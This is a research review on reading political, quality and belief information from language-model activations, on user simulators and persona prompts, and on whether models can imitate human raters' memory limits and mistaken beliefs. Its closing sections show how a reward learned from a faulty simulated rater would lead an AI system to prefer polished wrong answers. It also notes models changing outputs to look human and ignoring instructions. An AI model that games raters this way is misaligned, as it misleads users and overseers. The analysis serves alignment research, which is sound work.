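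Political scientists score lawmakers' ideology from their votes, on a scale called DW-NOMINATE that runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict this score from each of the model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words. Llama-2-7b has 1,024 attention heads. The researchers fitted the probes on half of the lawmakers, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

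The best probes ranked the held-out lawmakers in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.854 for Llama-2, 0.846 for Mistral and 0.861 for Vicuna. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so picking the best of many heads doesn't explain the result. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well.

Party membership explains much of it, though. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap in ideology, which is roughly true of this Congress. Three quarters of the variation in rank then lies between the parties. If a probe separates them perfectly, its overall rank correlation is

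0.75 + 0.25r

where r is the average rank correlation within a party. A probe that put each party's members in random order would still reach 0.75. Llama-2's 0.854 corresponds to an r of about 0.42, so the probe probably picks up some differences between moderates and hardliners, but far fewer than the headline figure suggests.

Kim and colleagues also discuss the possibility that, given the names, the models might simply have memorised the published scores. To check, the researchers applied the same probes, without refitting, while the models produced statements from 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' political slant at 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so the probes must have found something more general than memorised scores.

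They also steered the models along the probes' directions while the models wrote about nine issues, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o rated the essays' slant, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten human annotators. Steering strength correlated with slant at 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna, in the settings with the most attention heads. The essay prompts named no politician, so the directions affect a model's stance even when it has no politician's name to rely on.

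### A partisan direction in tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a similar direction without asking a model to play a role. She gave Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model, 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and fitted probes to predict the author's party from the model's activations. At the eighteenth layer, the probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right for only 64.4% of the tweets.

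As Tam notes, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first measures ranking and the second measures single guesses, many of them about tweets with no political content. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that the activations contain more information about party than the model's answers reflect. The size of the gap depends partly on how she divided the data. With hundreds of tweets per member, a random split would put the same authors in both the fitting and test sets, and a probe could score higher by recognising their habits.

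Steering along this direction changed how the model completed sentences. After "Medicare for All would", steering left produced a promise of insurance for every American, and steering right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers", with an invented quotation from a Republican congressman. However, the direction did not always determine the viewpoint. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it, and removing the partisan component from the Medicare sentence left a recognisably conservative completion.

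The steering experiments show that a partisan signal, once present, can change a model's answer. She concludes in her paper that models adapt their answers to the politics they infer in a user, but the experiments don't establish this because she supplied the signal by hand.

### A viewpoint or a name

When a model writes as Bernie Sanders, a probe might detect that it has taken on a left-wing viewpoint, or only that the prompt mentions a left-wing politician. Emneby and colleagues could read a person's year of birth from the activations for a name, but that doesn't mean the model had taken on the person's age.

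To separate the two, let V be the ideology of the viewpoint the model has to voice and N the ideology of the person the prompt names, both from −1 to 1. A probe's reading might then be

reading = aV + bN

In the lawmaker prompts V always equals N, so the reading is (a + b)V and a can't be separated from b. The news outlet prompts have the same problem because the outlets' names also come with a known slant. Prompts in which the viewpoint and the name disagree would provide the needed control.

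| Prompt | Reading if the probe tracks the viewpoint | Reading if it tracks the name |
|---|---|---|
| A statement by Bernie Sanders | Liberal | Liberal |
| A conservative senator's statement about Bernie Sanders | Conservative | Liberal |
| A sentence about where Bernie Sanders was born | Near zero | Liberal |
| A statement by an invented senator, after a list of conservative votes | Conservative | Near zero |

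The second prompt gives a reading of about a − b, so a and b can be worked out from the first two readings. The fourth prompt controls for any effect the word "conservative" itself has on the probe.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) come close to the fourth prompt by not using names. They told eight models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, to respond "as an American liberal Democrat" or "as an American conservative Republican". They then recorded activations for 9,493 common words and compared them with directions built from pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and liberal–conservative.

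In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative direction was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad direction (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words towards the liberal end also tended towards the good end, with a correlation of 0.75. Under the conservative persona, words towards the conservative end tended towards the good end, with a correlation of 0.79. The differences between the two personas were similar across models, and they resembled the differences between simpler word models that the researchers trained on liberal and conservative texts.

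A stored fact about one politician can't produce this pattern. A change in how thousands of ordinary words relate to "good" looks more like a viewpoint than a label. However, the persona prompts still contain the words "liberal" and "conservative", and some of the shift may come from the model tracking which side it has to favour.

Kozlowski and colleagues also ran a version of the fixed-probe test needed for the belief prompt. They fitted truth probes on uncontroversial statements with no persona in the prompt, then applied them unchanged to disputed political claims while the model had a persona. The probes' truth ratings shifted toward the persona's views. Lang and Forré's second step requires this kind of shift, and a short instruction was enough to produce it.

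It is less certain what the shift represents. When the model has no persona and the statement is uncontroversial, the statement's truth coincides with whether the model is about to call it true, so a probe fitted on such statements could rely on either. The researchers also measured activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is preparing its answer. When they averaged activations over the whole user prompt instead, the differences between the personas' word directions were about half as large. Some of the shift may therefore reflect the upcoming answer rather than the model's representation of the facts. Disputed political claims are poorly suited to separating the two, because many have no agreed truth against which to check the persona's answer.

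## Simulated ratings compared with real users and with the model's activations

The task closest to the belief prompt is predicting how people rate an AI system's output. Unlike disputed political claims, much of that output can be checked against the facts. The wording of the request matters because rating an answer accurately and rating it as people would are different tasks. If a chatbot supports a legal argument with an invented court case, a model asked for an accurate rating should notice and give the answer a low score. The same model should give it a high score when asked to rate it as a layman would, since few laymen would look the case up.

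When an answer has no hidden flaw, the two instructions should lead to much the same rating. A model told to imitate people can therefore match human ratings well overall just by judging competently, so a good match doesn't show that it would also make people's mistakes.

### Simulators that evaluate before they reply

A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use simulators to test and train assistants without paying people to talk to them. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators that also rate each of the assistant's replies. They wanted ratings because users often don't say what they think of a reply, and someone who gets an incomplete answer may simply rephrase the request.

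Before writing the user's next message, the simulator writes a short evaluation. It consists of a first-person thought, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instruction (yes, no or partially), a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a brief summary of any feedback. Naous and colleagues call the evaluation "latent", but it is ordinary text, kept separate from the message, and they did not look at activations. In Lang and Forré's terms, "the assistant followed the instruction" is a feature, and the simulator's judgement of it is a written feature belief.

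The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The users had not recorded what they thought of the replies, so Naous and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstruct it. Gemini read each conversation up to and including the user's next message, then wrote the evaluation the user had supposedly made before typing that message. Of the 238,636 evaluations, 14% were critiques and 1% were praise. The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights to write both the evaluation and the user's next message.

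The instructions to Gemini partly describe a fallible rater. They restrict the thought to things a normal person can check at a glance, and in one sample evaluation the user approves a list of calorie figures without verifying them. But Gemini must also take the objective quality of the reply into account. In another sample, a user asks for a script that uses the program awk, gets one that uses grep, and answers "ok that works". In the evaluation, the user notices the missing awk and gives the reply a 3, although nothing in the message suggests that they noticed. A simulator trained on such labels learns to credit people with spotting flaws they may have missed, even though it is supposed to share raters' false beliefs.

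For comparison, Naous and colleagues prompted versions of the same models that Google had already trained to follow instructions. The prompt told the model to act as a human user with a given goal, who makes typos and is lazy about typing, and to rate its satisfaction on the same scale. These prompted simulators weren't trained on the WildChat conversations, and they gave the rating without writing a thought first. The lack of a written thought probably doesn't explain the difference in ratings, because a 12-billion-weight simulator trained to write only the rating had a rank correlation of 0.447 with Gemini's reconstructed ratings, compared with 0.426 for one trained to write the whole evaluation.

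Those reconstructed ratings are Gemini's estimates of people's ratings. On held-out WildChat conversations, the trained Gemma simulators matched them slightly better than the prompted ones at every model size, by 0.025 to 0.051. Prompted Gemini matched them best, at 0.490, but it was being compared with its own estimates.

SimulatorArena provides a better test, with 909 conversations in which people wrote a document with an AI assistant or had it tutor them in maths, and then rated the assistant themselves. Naous and colleagues averaged each simulator's ratings over a conversation and compared the average with the person's rating. They repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the rank correlations.

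| Model | Documents (459): prompted | Documents: trained | Maths (450): prompted | Maths: trained | All: prompted | All: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 0.073 | 0.273 | 0.378 | 0.440 | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.158 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.412 | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.390 | 0.343 | 0.383 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.227 | 0.394 | 0.224 | 0.363 | 0.253 | 0.392 |
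| Qwen 7B | 0.282 | 0.345 | 0.129 | 0.384 | 0.240 | 0.398 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.331 | 0.313 | 0.323 | 0.418 | 0.339 | 0.386 |

Training raised the correlation in ten of the twelve single-task comparisons. It lowered the correlation for the largest Gemma model on maths and the largest Qwen model on documents, though neither drop is statistically significant. Over all 909 conversations, the gains are significant for the four smaller models but not for the two largest, where they are only about 0.04.

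The trained simulators score between 0.38 and 0.40 whatever their size, while the prompted ones mostly improve with size. A much larger prompted model might match the trained ones, which would be encouraging for a method that relies on a prompt alone. Naous and colleagues tried prompted Gemini only on WildChat, so the SimulatorArena results don't show whether a larger prompted model would do so. At a correlation of 0.4, the simulated ranking still accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the human one. Some of the rest is presumably noise that no simulator could predict.

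The trained simulators also often did not complain when the real user had. The 27-billion-parameter version complained in 56% of these cases, compared with 61% for a simulator trained on the users' messages without any evaluations and 60% for the prompted simulator.

Naous and colleagues then used the simulated ratings as the reward for training a small assistant. The share of task requirements it met, as judged by Gemini, rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training on a separate judge model's ratings gave 41.1% but took more than twice the computation, and training on a prompted simulator's own ratings gave 40.5%. Lang and Forré would object to this use, because a perfect simulated user would approve of the hand in front of the ball as readily as a real user would.

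### Written ratings and ratings from inside the model

A model that rates an answer "7" may have more information about it than the number conveys. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares models' written ratings with ratings calculated from the models' probabilities and activations.

The written ratings were inconsistent. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 models rate the same responses ten times each, with some randomness in word choice, and even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70 to 80% of the time. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it rated both the same in 42.5%.

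The researchers tried three alternatives:

- A weighted rating averages the numbers on the scale according to the probability that the model will write each one. If it would write 7 with a probability of 60% and 8 with 40%, the rating is 7.4. With 70% and 30%, it is 7.3, although the most likely written rating is 7 in both cases.
- A yes-or-no rating is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good.
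- A probe rating comes from a linear probe on the activations at the point where the model is about to write its verdict. Girrbach and colleagues fitted the probe to separate good responses from bad ones.

The ratings were tested in three ways. Ten benchmarks contain pairs of responses, and the score is the share of pairs in which the rating favours the response that people or GPT-4 preferred. Other benchmarks contain numerical ratings by people or GPT-4, and the score is the correlation between those and the ratings being tested. The third test uses 1,000 prompts, each answered by 22 models, and the score is the rank correlation between the ratings and GPT-5 Mini's ranking of the responses to each prompt. The table gives the averages for two models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, with the probe fitted on GPT-4's preferences.

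| Rating | Pairs: Phi-4 | Pairs: Qwen3 | Numerical ratings: Phi-4 | Numerical ratings: Qwen3 | Rankings: Phi-4 | Rankings: Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, ten-point scale | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.15 |
| Yes-or-no | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The probe ranks responses better than the written rating does, but it matches numerical scores less well. Part of its advantage on pairs comes from avoiding ties, which the researchers broke at random for the written ratings. It probably does worse on numerical scores because it was trained only to separate good from bad, which tends to push a probe's outputs towards the two extremes.

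The probe is most useful when a model's probabilities are poor. Qwen3's weighted ratings were worse than the ratings it wrote. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned to judge responses, failed to follow the new prompts and scored 0.07 on pairs with the yes-or-no method. A probe on its activations scored 0.73, compared with 0.66 for its written ratings. A model's activations can therefore contain useful information about quality that its output does not reflect.

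This resembles the third step of Lang and Forré's procedure, which trains a probe to predict ratings from a prompted model's activations. However, Girrbach and colleagues prompted the model to be a strict evaluator and to consider factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety, so its task was to rate responses well rather than as a typical human would. The labels for fitting the probes also came from models, either from GPT-4's preferences or from a rule that counted strong models' responses as good and weak models' responses as bad. Such a probe most likely picks up the model's own assessment of the response.

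On BiGGen Bench, Phi-4's weighted ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with GPT-4's ratings but only 0.47 with human ratings, which suggests that GPT-4's opinion can be far from people's. The gap may exaggerate that difference, because the human ratings are probably noisier and there are far fewer of them. On FLASK, which has GPT-4 and human ratings for the same number of responses, the two correlations were almost the same (0.51 and 0.50).

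Girrbach and colleagues considered human votes from LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, but found the signal too weak to be useful for fitting probes. This is more worrying for the belief prompt, because Lang and Forré's procedure is meant to learn what people value and so can't replace human ratings with GPT-4's. The procedure might need more ratings than these probes did, or more careful ones.

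### Telling the model who the rater is

A prompt can also describe a rater more specific than "a typical human evaluator". *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tells a model to role-play a user of a given gender, race, age and education, and then to evaluate an AI assistant's response.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether such descriptions bring a model's ratings closer to those of the people described. It used 971 people's ratings of how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. None of these texts were AI output, but the study compares whole distributions of ratings, which is an advantage over comparing averages.

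One comment, about abortion laws, shows why that matters. On a scale from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), four men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both averages are 2.5, a rating that nobody gave. Occhipinti and colleagues measure the difference by how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other:

distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

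where P₁ is the share of ratings at 1 in the first distribution, P₂ the share at 1 or 2, and so on, and the Qs are the same for the second distribution. For the men and women, the distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. Similarity is one minus a quarter of the distance, so it is 0.75. A model that predicted the men's ratings for the women would get their average exactly right and still lose a quarter of the possible score.

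When the prompt didn't describe the rater, the 23 models in the study generally matched White, college-educated annotators best. A model simply asked to rate therefore gives ratings closer to some people's than to others', and the word "typical" in a belief prompt may not correct this.

Describing the rater improved ten of the eleven base models, which are trained only to predict text. For the twelve models further trained to follow instructions, it made almost no difference on average, with small gains for some groups and losses for others. Describing a Black annotator lowered these models' similarity to real Black annotators by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

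The models seem to have followed a stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, and describing the annotator as Black raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were within 0.003 of the average, but describing the annotator as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but describing the annotator as Asian raised the models' ratings.

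Descriptions did tend to improve agreement on politeness, but this was because the models' ratings were too low without them. They averaged 0.38 for the emails, against 0.58 for people, so almost any increase helped. A belief prompt could improve agreement in the same way, by making a model more generous overall without making it share any particular belief.

Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution for a single text often comes from one or two people. When Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their group comparisons with equal numbers of annotators and with only the most common rating, the gaps between groups shrank but the main pattern remained. The better results for base models are a reason to try the belief prompt on a base model too, even though base models matched people less well to begin with.

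Newer or larger models don't obviously solve the problem. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.2, found that persona prompts gave the most variable results of the prompting methods it compared, and frequently the worst. For AI-generated images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that telling a Gemma-based model which group to represent raised the rank correlation between its safety ratings and people's from 0.024 to 0.23.

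In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) prompted five models with every combination of the available facts about annotators. The models' ratings usually agreed best with the annotators' when the prompt included a few facts or none. The researchers also recorded which neurons (a model's individual units) were most active while the model wrote its answer, and counted those that were among the most active only when the prompt described the annotator.

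A larger change in the active neurons did not reliably mean better agreement with real users. Across the facts tested, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.77 for Qwen on toxic comments to −0.98 for Gemma on emotions. Each correlation rests on only five to nine facts, so the extremes mean little. But the DeepSeek model, whose active neurons changed most, rated toxic comments best with no description. A belief prompt could likewise change a model's activations a lot without moving them towards what the rater believes.

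### Mistakes that a correlation can miss

A simulator's correlation with human ratings reveals little about whether it reproduces the mistakes that raters share, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 75% of the variation in one person's ratings comes from real quality, 5% from mistakes that all raters share, and 20% from the person's own mistakes and moods, and that these three sources are unrelated. The table compares a simulator whose ratings match real quality exactly with one that also reproduces every shared mistake.

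| Simulator | Correlation with one person | Correlation with the average of 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Never fooled | √0.75 = 0.87 | √(0.75/0.81) = 0.96 |
| Fooled whenever raters all are | √0.80 = 0.89 | √(0.80/0.81) = 0.99 |

Averaging over 20 people shrinks the individual part from 20% to 1%, which is why the total falls to 0.81. Only the second simulator could help find raters' false beliefs, but its advantage is 0.02 or 0.03, and the SimulatorArena comparisons are too imprecise to detect a difference that small. The first simulator also looks almost perfect when compared with the average, even though it makes none of the raters' mistakes.

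Averaging over the things being rated has a similar effect. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges and people rated traits such as deference and guardedness in AI responses. Their ratings of single responses correlated at 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models that had written the responses. Pooling different tasks can also be misleading. In Morabito and colleagues' study, the correlation of about 0.3 between GPT-5 and human judges combines 0.575 for the image task with 0.171 for job messages and 0.156 for acronyms.

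A more direct test would compare ratings only on items that people are known to have misjudged. Such items might come from DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations and experts supplied a reference answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted a separate model to each person's judgements and found views that a majority vote would have hidden. For example, annotators objected to a chatbot's follow-up questions, especially ones that encouraged discussion of controversial topics. But people who dislike such questions haven't necessarily made a mistake, since they may have different values from the experts.

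Questions with a checkable answer avoid that difficulty. Recchia and colleagues, for instance, recorded how confident people were in wrong answers from GPT-4. A model that rates well should reject those answers, while one that rates as people would should match people's confidence in them.

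## Asking a model to have human limits and mistaken beliefs

To share people's confidence in a wrong answer, a model has to overlook the same things they do. Developers train models to be right, so asking a model to have human limits and mistaken beliefs works against much of its training. A simulated evaluator can fail by staying too accurate, by making as many mistakes as people do but on different items, or by making mistakes that follow a stereotype. Experiments with memory tests, school exams and false news stories have produced all three failures. These experiments mostly measure models' answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how the belief prompt affects activations.

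### Ten memory tests

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 Americans and nine language models the same ten memory tests. They repeated lists of digits forwards and backwards, spotted repeated letters and words, and kept track of which city each of several people lived in. They also answered questions about an article and a story, retold another story, and worked from a map and a set of crafting recipes that they could no longer see. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two Llama models and five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

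Each model took each test 50 times with each of three prompts. The first only described the task. The second told the model to simulate a human participant and described the conditions people worked under, such as having three minutes to read the article. The third also told it to behave as realistically as possible, and added that "humans have limited memory and therefore sometimes make mistakes".

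In the digit test, digits appear one at a time, and the participant then types the whole list. There are two lists of each length, and the test stops after two errors at the same length. The score is the greatest length at which the participant got both lists right. People averaged 6.88 digits. With the plain task description, all nine models scored 20. Telling them to simulate a participant changed nothing for eight models and lowered the ninth to 19.84. With the reminder about memory, five models still scored 20 and one scored 19.38. Two small Qwen models fell to about 13, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell to 4.34, below the human average.

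The table gives average scores on five of the tests for GPT-5.4 and for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the model that responded most to the reminder.

| Test | People | GPT-5.4: task only | GPT-5.4: participant | GPT-5.4: reminder | Qwen: task only | Qwen: participant | Qwen: reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6.88 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 19.84 | 4.34 |
| Repeated words | 34.49 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.46 | 55.80 |
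| Who lives where | 6.79 | 8.84 | 9.96 | 10.00 | 4.56 | 7.12 | 7.88 |
| Article questions (of 10) | 7.08 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.76 |
| Retelling (similarity) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4 remembered where people lived better when it was asked to act human. The prompts helped many models only on the story-retelling test, where a looser paraphrase is enough to lower the score. The reminder hardly affected any model on the article questions, which are the closest to an evaluator's work.

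Wang and colleagues summarise each comparison as "humanlikeness", the same measure of similarity between distributions that Occhipinti and colleagues used for ratings. Averaged over the ten tests, the reminder raised it by 0.012 for GPT-5.4, by 0.133 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and not at all for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can score higher on this measure without behaving more like a person. In one condition, Llama 3 8B could not recall even the shortest lists of digits, but its humanlikeness on that test was 0.68, up from 0.32 when it had recalled everything. The score rose because recalling no digits is closer to the human span of seven than recalling twenty is.

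Other work describes the same tendency to stay too accurate. *StudentSim* (2026) discusses it as the "competence paradox", in which a capable model told to act as a learner with partial knowledge falls back on its own reasoning and helpfulness. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models, including base models, struggle to "unknow" things. Base models do reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. The paper is exploring one remedy, a second model that estimates how likely a given person is to know a fact and lets the first model use the fact with that probability.

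*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect often led both people and models to make mistakes. A model simulating raters would reproduce such mistakes without any prompt. But Lang and Forré's procedure requires the unprompted model to be more accurate than the rater. On these problems it isn't, so the same mistake would enter both sets of activations.

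### Limiting what the model can see

Wang and colleagues had more success when they made models answer from limited notes instead of the original material. Their "compactor" lets a model read everything and save notes in at most four slots, a common estimate of how many chunks of information people can hold in mind. This raised average humanlikeness by 0.117 for GPT-5.4 and by 0.263 for the small Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. Claude Opus 4.6 still recalled all 20 digits, presumably because it packed long runs of digits into single slots, although the instructions forbade it.

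This resembles hiding information from the model that stands in for the rater, and it has the same limitation. An evaluator who forgot a paragraph has no belief about it, but the raters who approved the robot hand had a definite, false belief.

Examples of human performance helped only on the test they came from. GPT-5.4 became more human-like at recalling digits after reading five participants' results on that test, but reading their results on the word test made little difference to its digit recall. This suggests that a belief prompt with a few examples of people misjudging legal arguments might not teach a model how people misjudge medical ones.

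### The right number of mistakes in the wrong places

When models did get digits wrong, their errors differed from people's. With the memory reminder, 87% of their wrong lists had the correct length, compared with 55% of people's. A typical wrong answer reproduced an eleven-digit list with one digit changed in the middle. People lose their place, so after one wrong digit their next was also wrong 71.2% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the models. The compactor's rate was higher than people's, at 94.1%, because it tended to drop the end of the list. A model that returns ten of eleven digits in order probably still represents the whole list correctly and has changed one digit in its output to look human.

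Exams allow a closer check because researchers can compare how hard each question is for people and for the simulation. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to reading questions. They told six models to answer as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11 who might not always be right. The pupils were right 68.7% of the time, and the models were right between 95.6% and 98.5% of the time.

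Balog and Bakken then changed correct simulated answers to wrong ones at random until the average score matched the pupils'. After this change, the correlation between the questions' difficulty for the simulation and for the pupils was close to zero. Telling a model to be a below-average pupil was unreliable, and one of the two models they tried largely ignored the instruction.

As with Wang's group, a memory limit worked better. When the models could keep only four facts from each text, the best model's score came within about three percentage points of the pupils' average. But its correlation with the pupils on question difficulty was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between one half of the pupils and the other. Random guessing reached 0.41, probably because true-or-false questions are easier to guess than those with more options. The simulation therefore roughly matched the pupils' average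 score but was poor at predicting which questions they found hard. Keeping four random facts worked about as well as keeping the four most important ones.

Difficulty is easier to predict in some subjects. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulated pupils at several skill levels taking maths tests, and the correlation between its estimates of question difficulty and the real values reached as high as 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Models that were weaker at maths mostly simulated pupils better. But the simulations did not reliably predict which wrong option pupils would choose, which is what a belief model has to do. For example, two raters can both miss that a medical answer is wrong, one because they trust the dose and the other because they trust the diagnosis. They will react differently once someone corrects the dose.

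### Giving the model a group's beliefs

People hold false beliefs as well as forgetting things. In *BeliefSim*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which claims Americans would accept by telling models what similar people tend to believe. The researchers drew these beliefs from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes. They sorted 126 of its questions into seven kinds of belief that psychologists have linked to accepting misinformation: identity, trust in sources, style of thinking, belief in conspiracies, morals, emotions and reliance on mental shortcuts.

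A profile lists a group's most common answer to each of 126 questions. The groups are men and women, people aged 35 or under and 60 or over, rural and urban residents, and people who did and did not finish high school. The prompt gives the group and its beliefs, and tells the model to judge a claim in line with those beliefs "where reasonable". Some prompts also include two of the participant's own judgements of other claims. The profiles are cruder than the number of questions suggests, because men's and women's most common answers differ on only about 12% of them, and how often someone reads a newspaper is classified as a mental shortcut.

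The models had to predict individual people's judgements in two datasets. In the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), 409 people judged the same 100 claims as true or false. In PANDORA, 318 people each judged three rumours about news events and disasters.

The study's best-known figure, an accuracy of 92.4%, comes from two small classifiers rather than from prompting. Borah and colleagues trained the classifiers on the activations of Qwen2.5-14B without changing the model's weights. One learned to predict a group's survey answers, and the other combined that prediction with the claim to predict whether a person would accept it. They reached 92.4% on a second MIST study with new participants, where ordinary fine-tuning on the same judgements reached 72.0%. The method is close to a linear probe, and the result suggests that people's judgements can be read from a model's activations. However,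 the new participants judged claims from the same pool as the training data, so the classifiers could have learned how people generally answer each claim.

With prompts alone, adding a description of a group and its beliefs raised the reported average from 88.9% to 90.9% on MIST and from 56.8% to 65.6% on PANDORA. These gains are for whichever kind of belief worked best, which Borah and colleagues chose after seeing the results.

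The baselines also look doubtful. The study separately reports how often each model was right about the claims when given no description of a human evaluator. This should differ from how often it agreed with people, since people make mistakes. But for the six open models on the two collections, the two figures match to two decimal places in 11 of 12 cases. Most likely, one set of figures was reported in place of the other. That would also explain why Qwen apparently agreed with 96% of judgements on MIST without any training, while the trained classifiers reached only 79% on held-out data that came mostly from the same study.

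Grok-4-Fast, the one closed model, judged 97.7% of the MIST claims correctly. It agreed with people on 87.2% of judgements without a description, and on 88.6% when given a group and its beliefs. If these numbers are sound, the profile closed only a small part of the gap between the model's accuracy and its agreement with people, and the simulated judgements were still too accurate.

### Changing the description

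A model can also make more errors because it relies on stereotypes. To test for this, Borah and colleagues swapped the group in the prompt, for example replacing "completed high school" with its opposite, and counted how often the model's prediction changed. A change isn't necessarily a mistake, since some groups do accept certain claims more often. Their more informative test used only claims that both groups had judged alike, so the group description should make no difference.

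| Model | Predictions changed by swapping education: all claims | Claims both groups judged alike |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6% | 0% |

Llama-3-8B changed its prediction for a third of the claims on which education made no difference to real people. There were apparently only a few dozen such claims, but the rate for all claims is nearly the same, so the model's changes don't seem to depend on whether the education groups actually differ.

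A model whose predictions rarely change can still stereotype people by education. Mistral-7B never changed its prediction on the balanced claims, yet its explanations referred to the person's education in all 36 of the MIST cases. It wrote that educated people would be sceptical and that others might lack the knowledge to judge. The trained classifiers also changed almost 0% of their predictions. They avoid the stereotype, but they also simulate almost no differences between groups.

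*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* compares simulated survey respondents with real ones and points to a similar distortion, in which models give too much weight to a person's attitudes and too little to their social connections. This may be because attitudes are easy to turn into a story about why somebody believes a rumour.

### Learning a reward from a faulty simulation

The three failures have different effects on a reward learned with the simulation's help. Suppose raters score an answer 1 if they believe it is correct and 0 otherwise, and don't value polish itself. Answers are right or wrong and plain or polished, and all four combinations are equally common. Raters judge every answer correctly except the polished wrong ones, which they believe are correct.

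A reward probe fits these ratings with two weights, w₁ for "correct" and w₂ for "polished", using the simulated version of the raters' beliefs. If the simulation never mistakes a polished wrong answer for a right one, fitting the plain right answers requires w₁ = 1, the polished right ones w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the polished wrong ones w₂ = 1. No weights satisfy all three equations, and the least-squares fit is w₁ = w₂ = 2/3. When the probe is then applied to the true features, it gives a plain right answer a reward of w₁ and a polished wrong answer a reward of w₂.

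| Simulated evaluator | Plain right answer | Polished wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled by the same answers as the raters | 1 | 0 |
| Never fooled | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fooled by half of the wrong answers, at random | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Believes every answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A simulation that is never fooled misinterprets the raters' mistake as a preference for polish. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes the same error in a robot that watches somebody shop. The shopper can't judge the cheaper product on its merits, and a robot that doesn't account for this infers that they like flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot moves towards the opposite of what the person wants.

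The third row matches the raters' error rate, since they also believe half of the wrong answers, but it produces a worse ranking. The simulation now treats some plain wrong answers as ones the raters believed, when they rejected them, so the raters seem to care less about correctness. An AI system trained on this reward would prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one. So adjusting a simulation until its average accuracy looks human could do more harm than leaving it too accurate.

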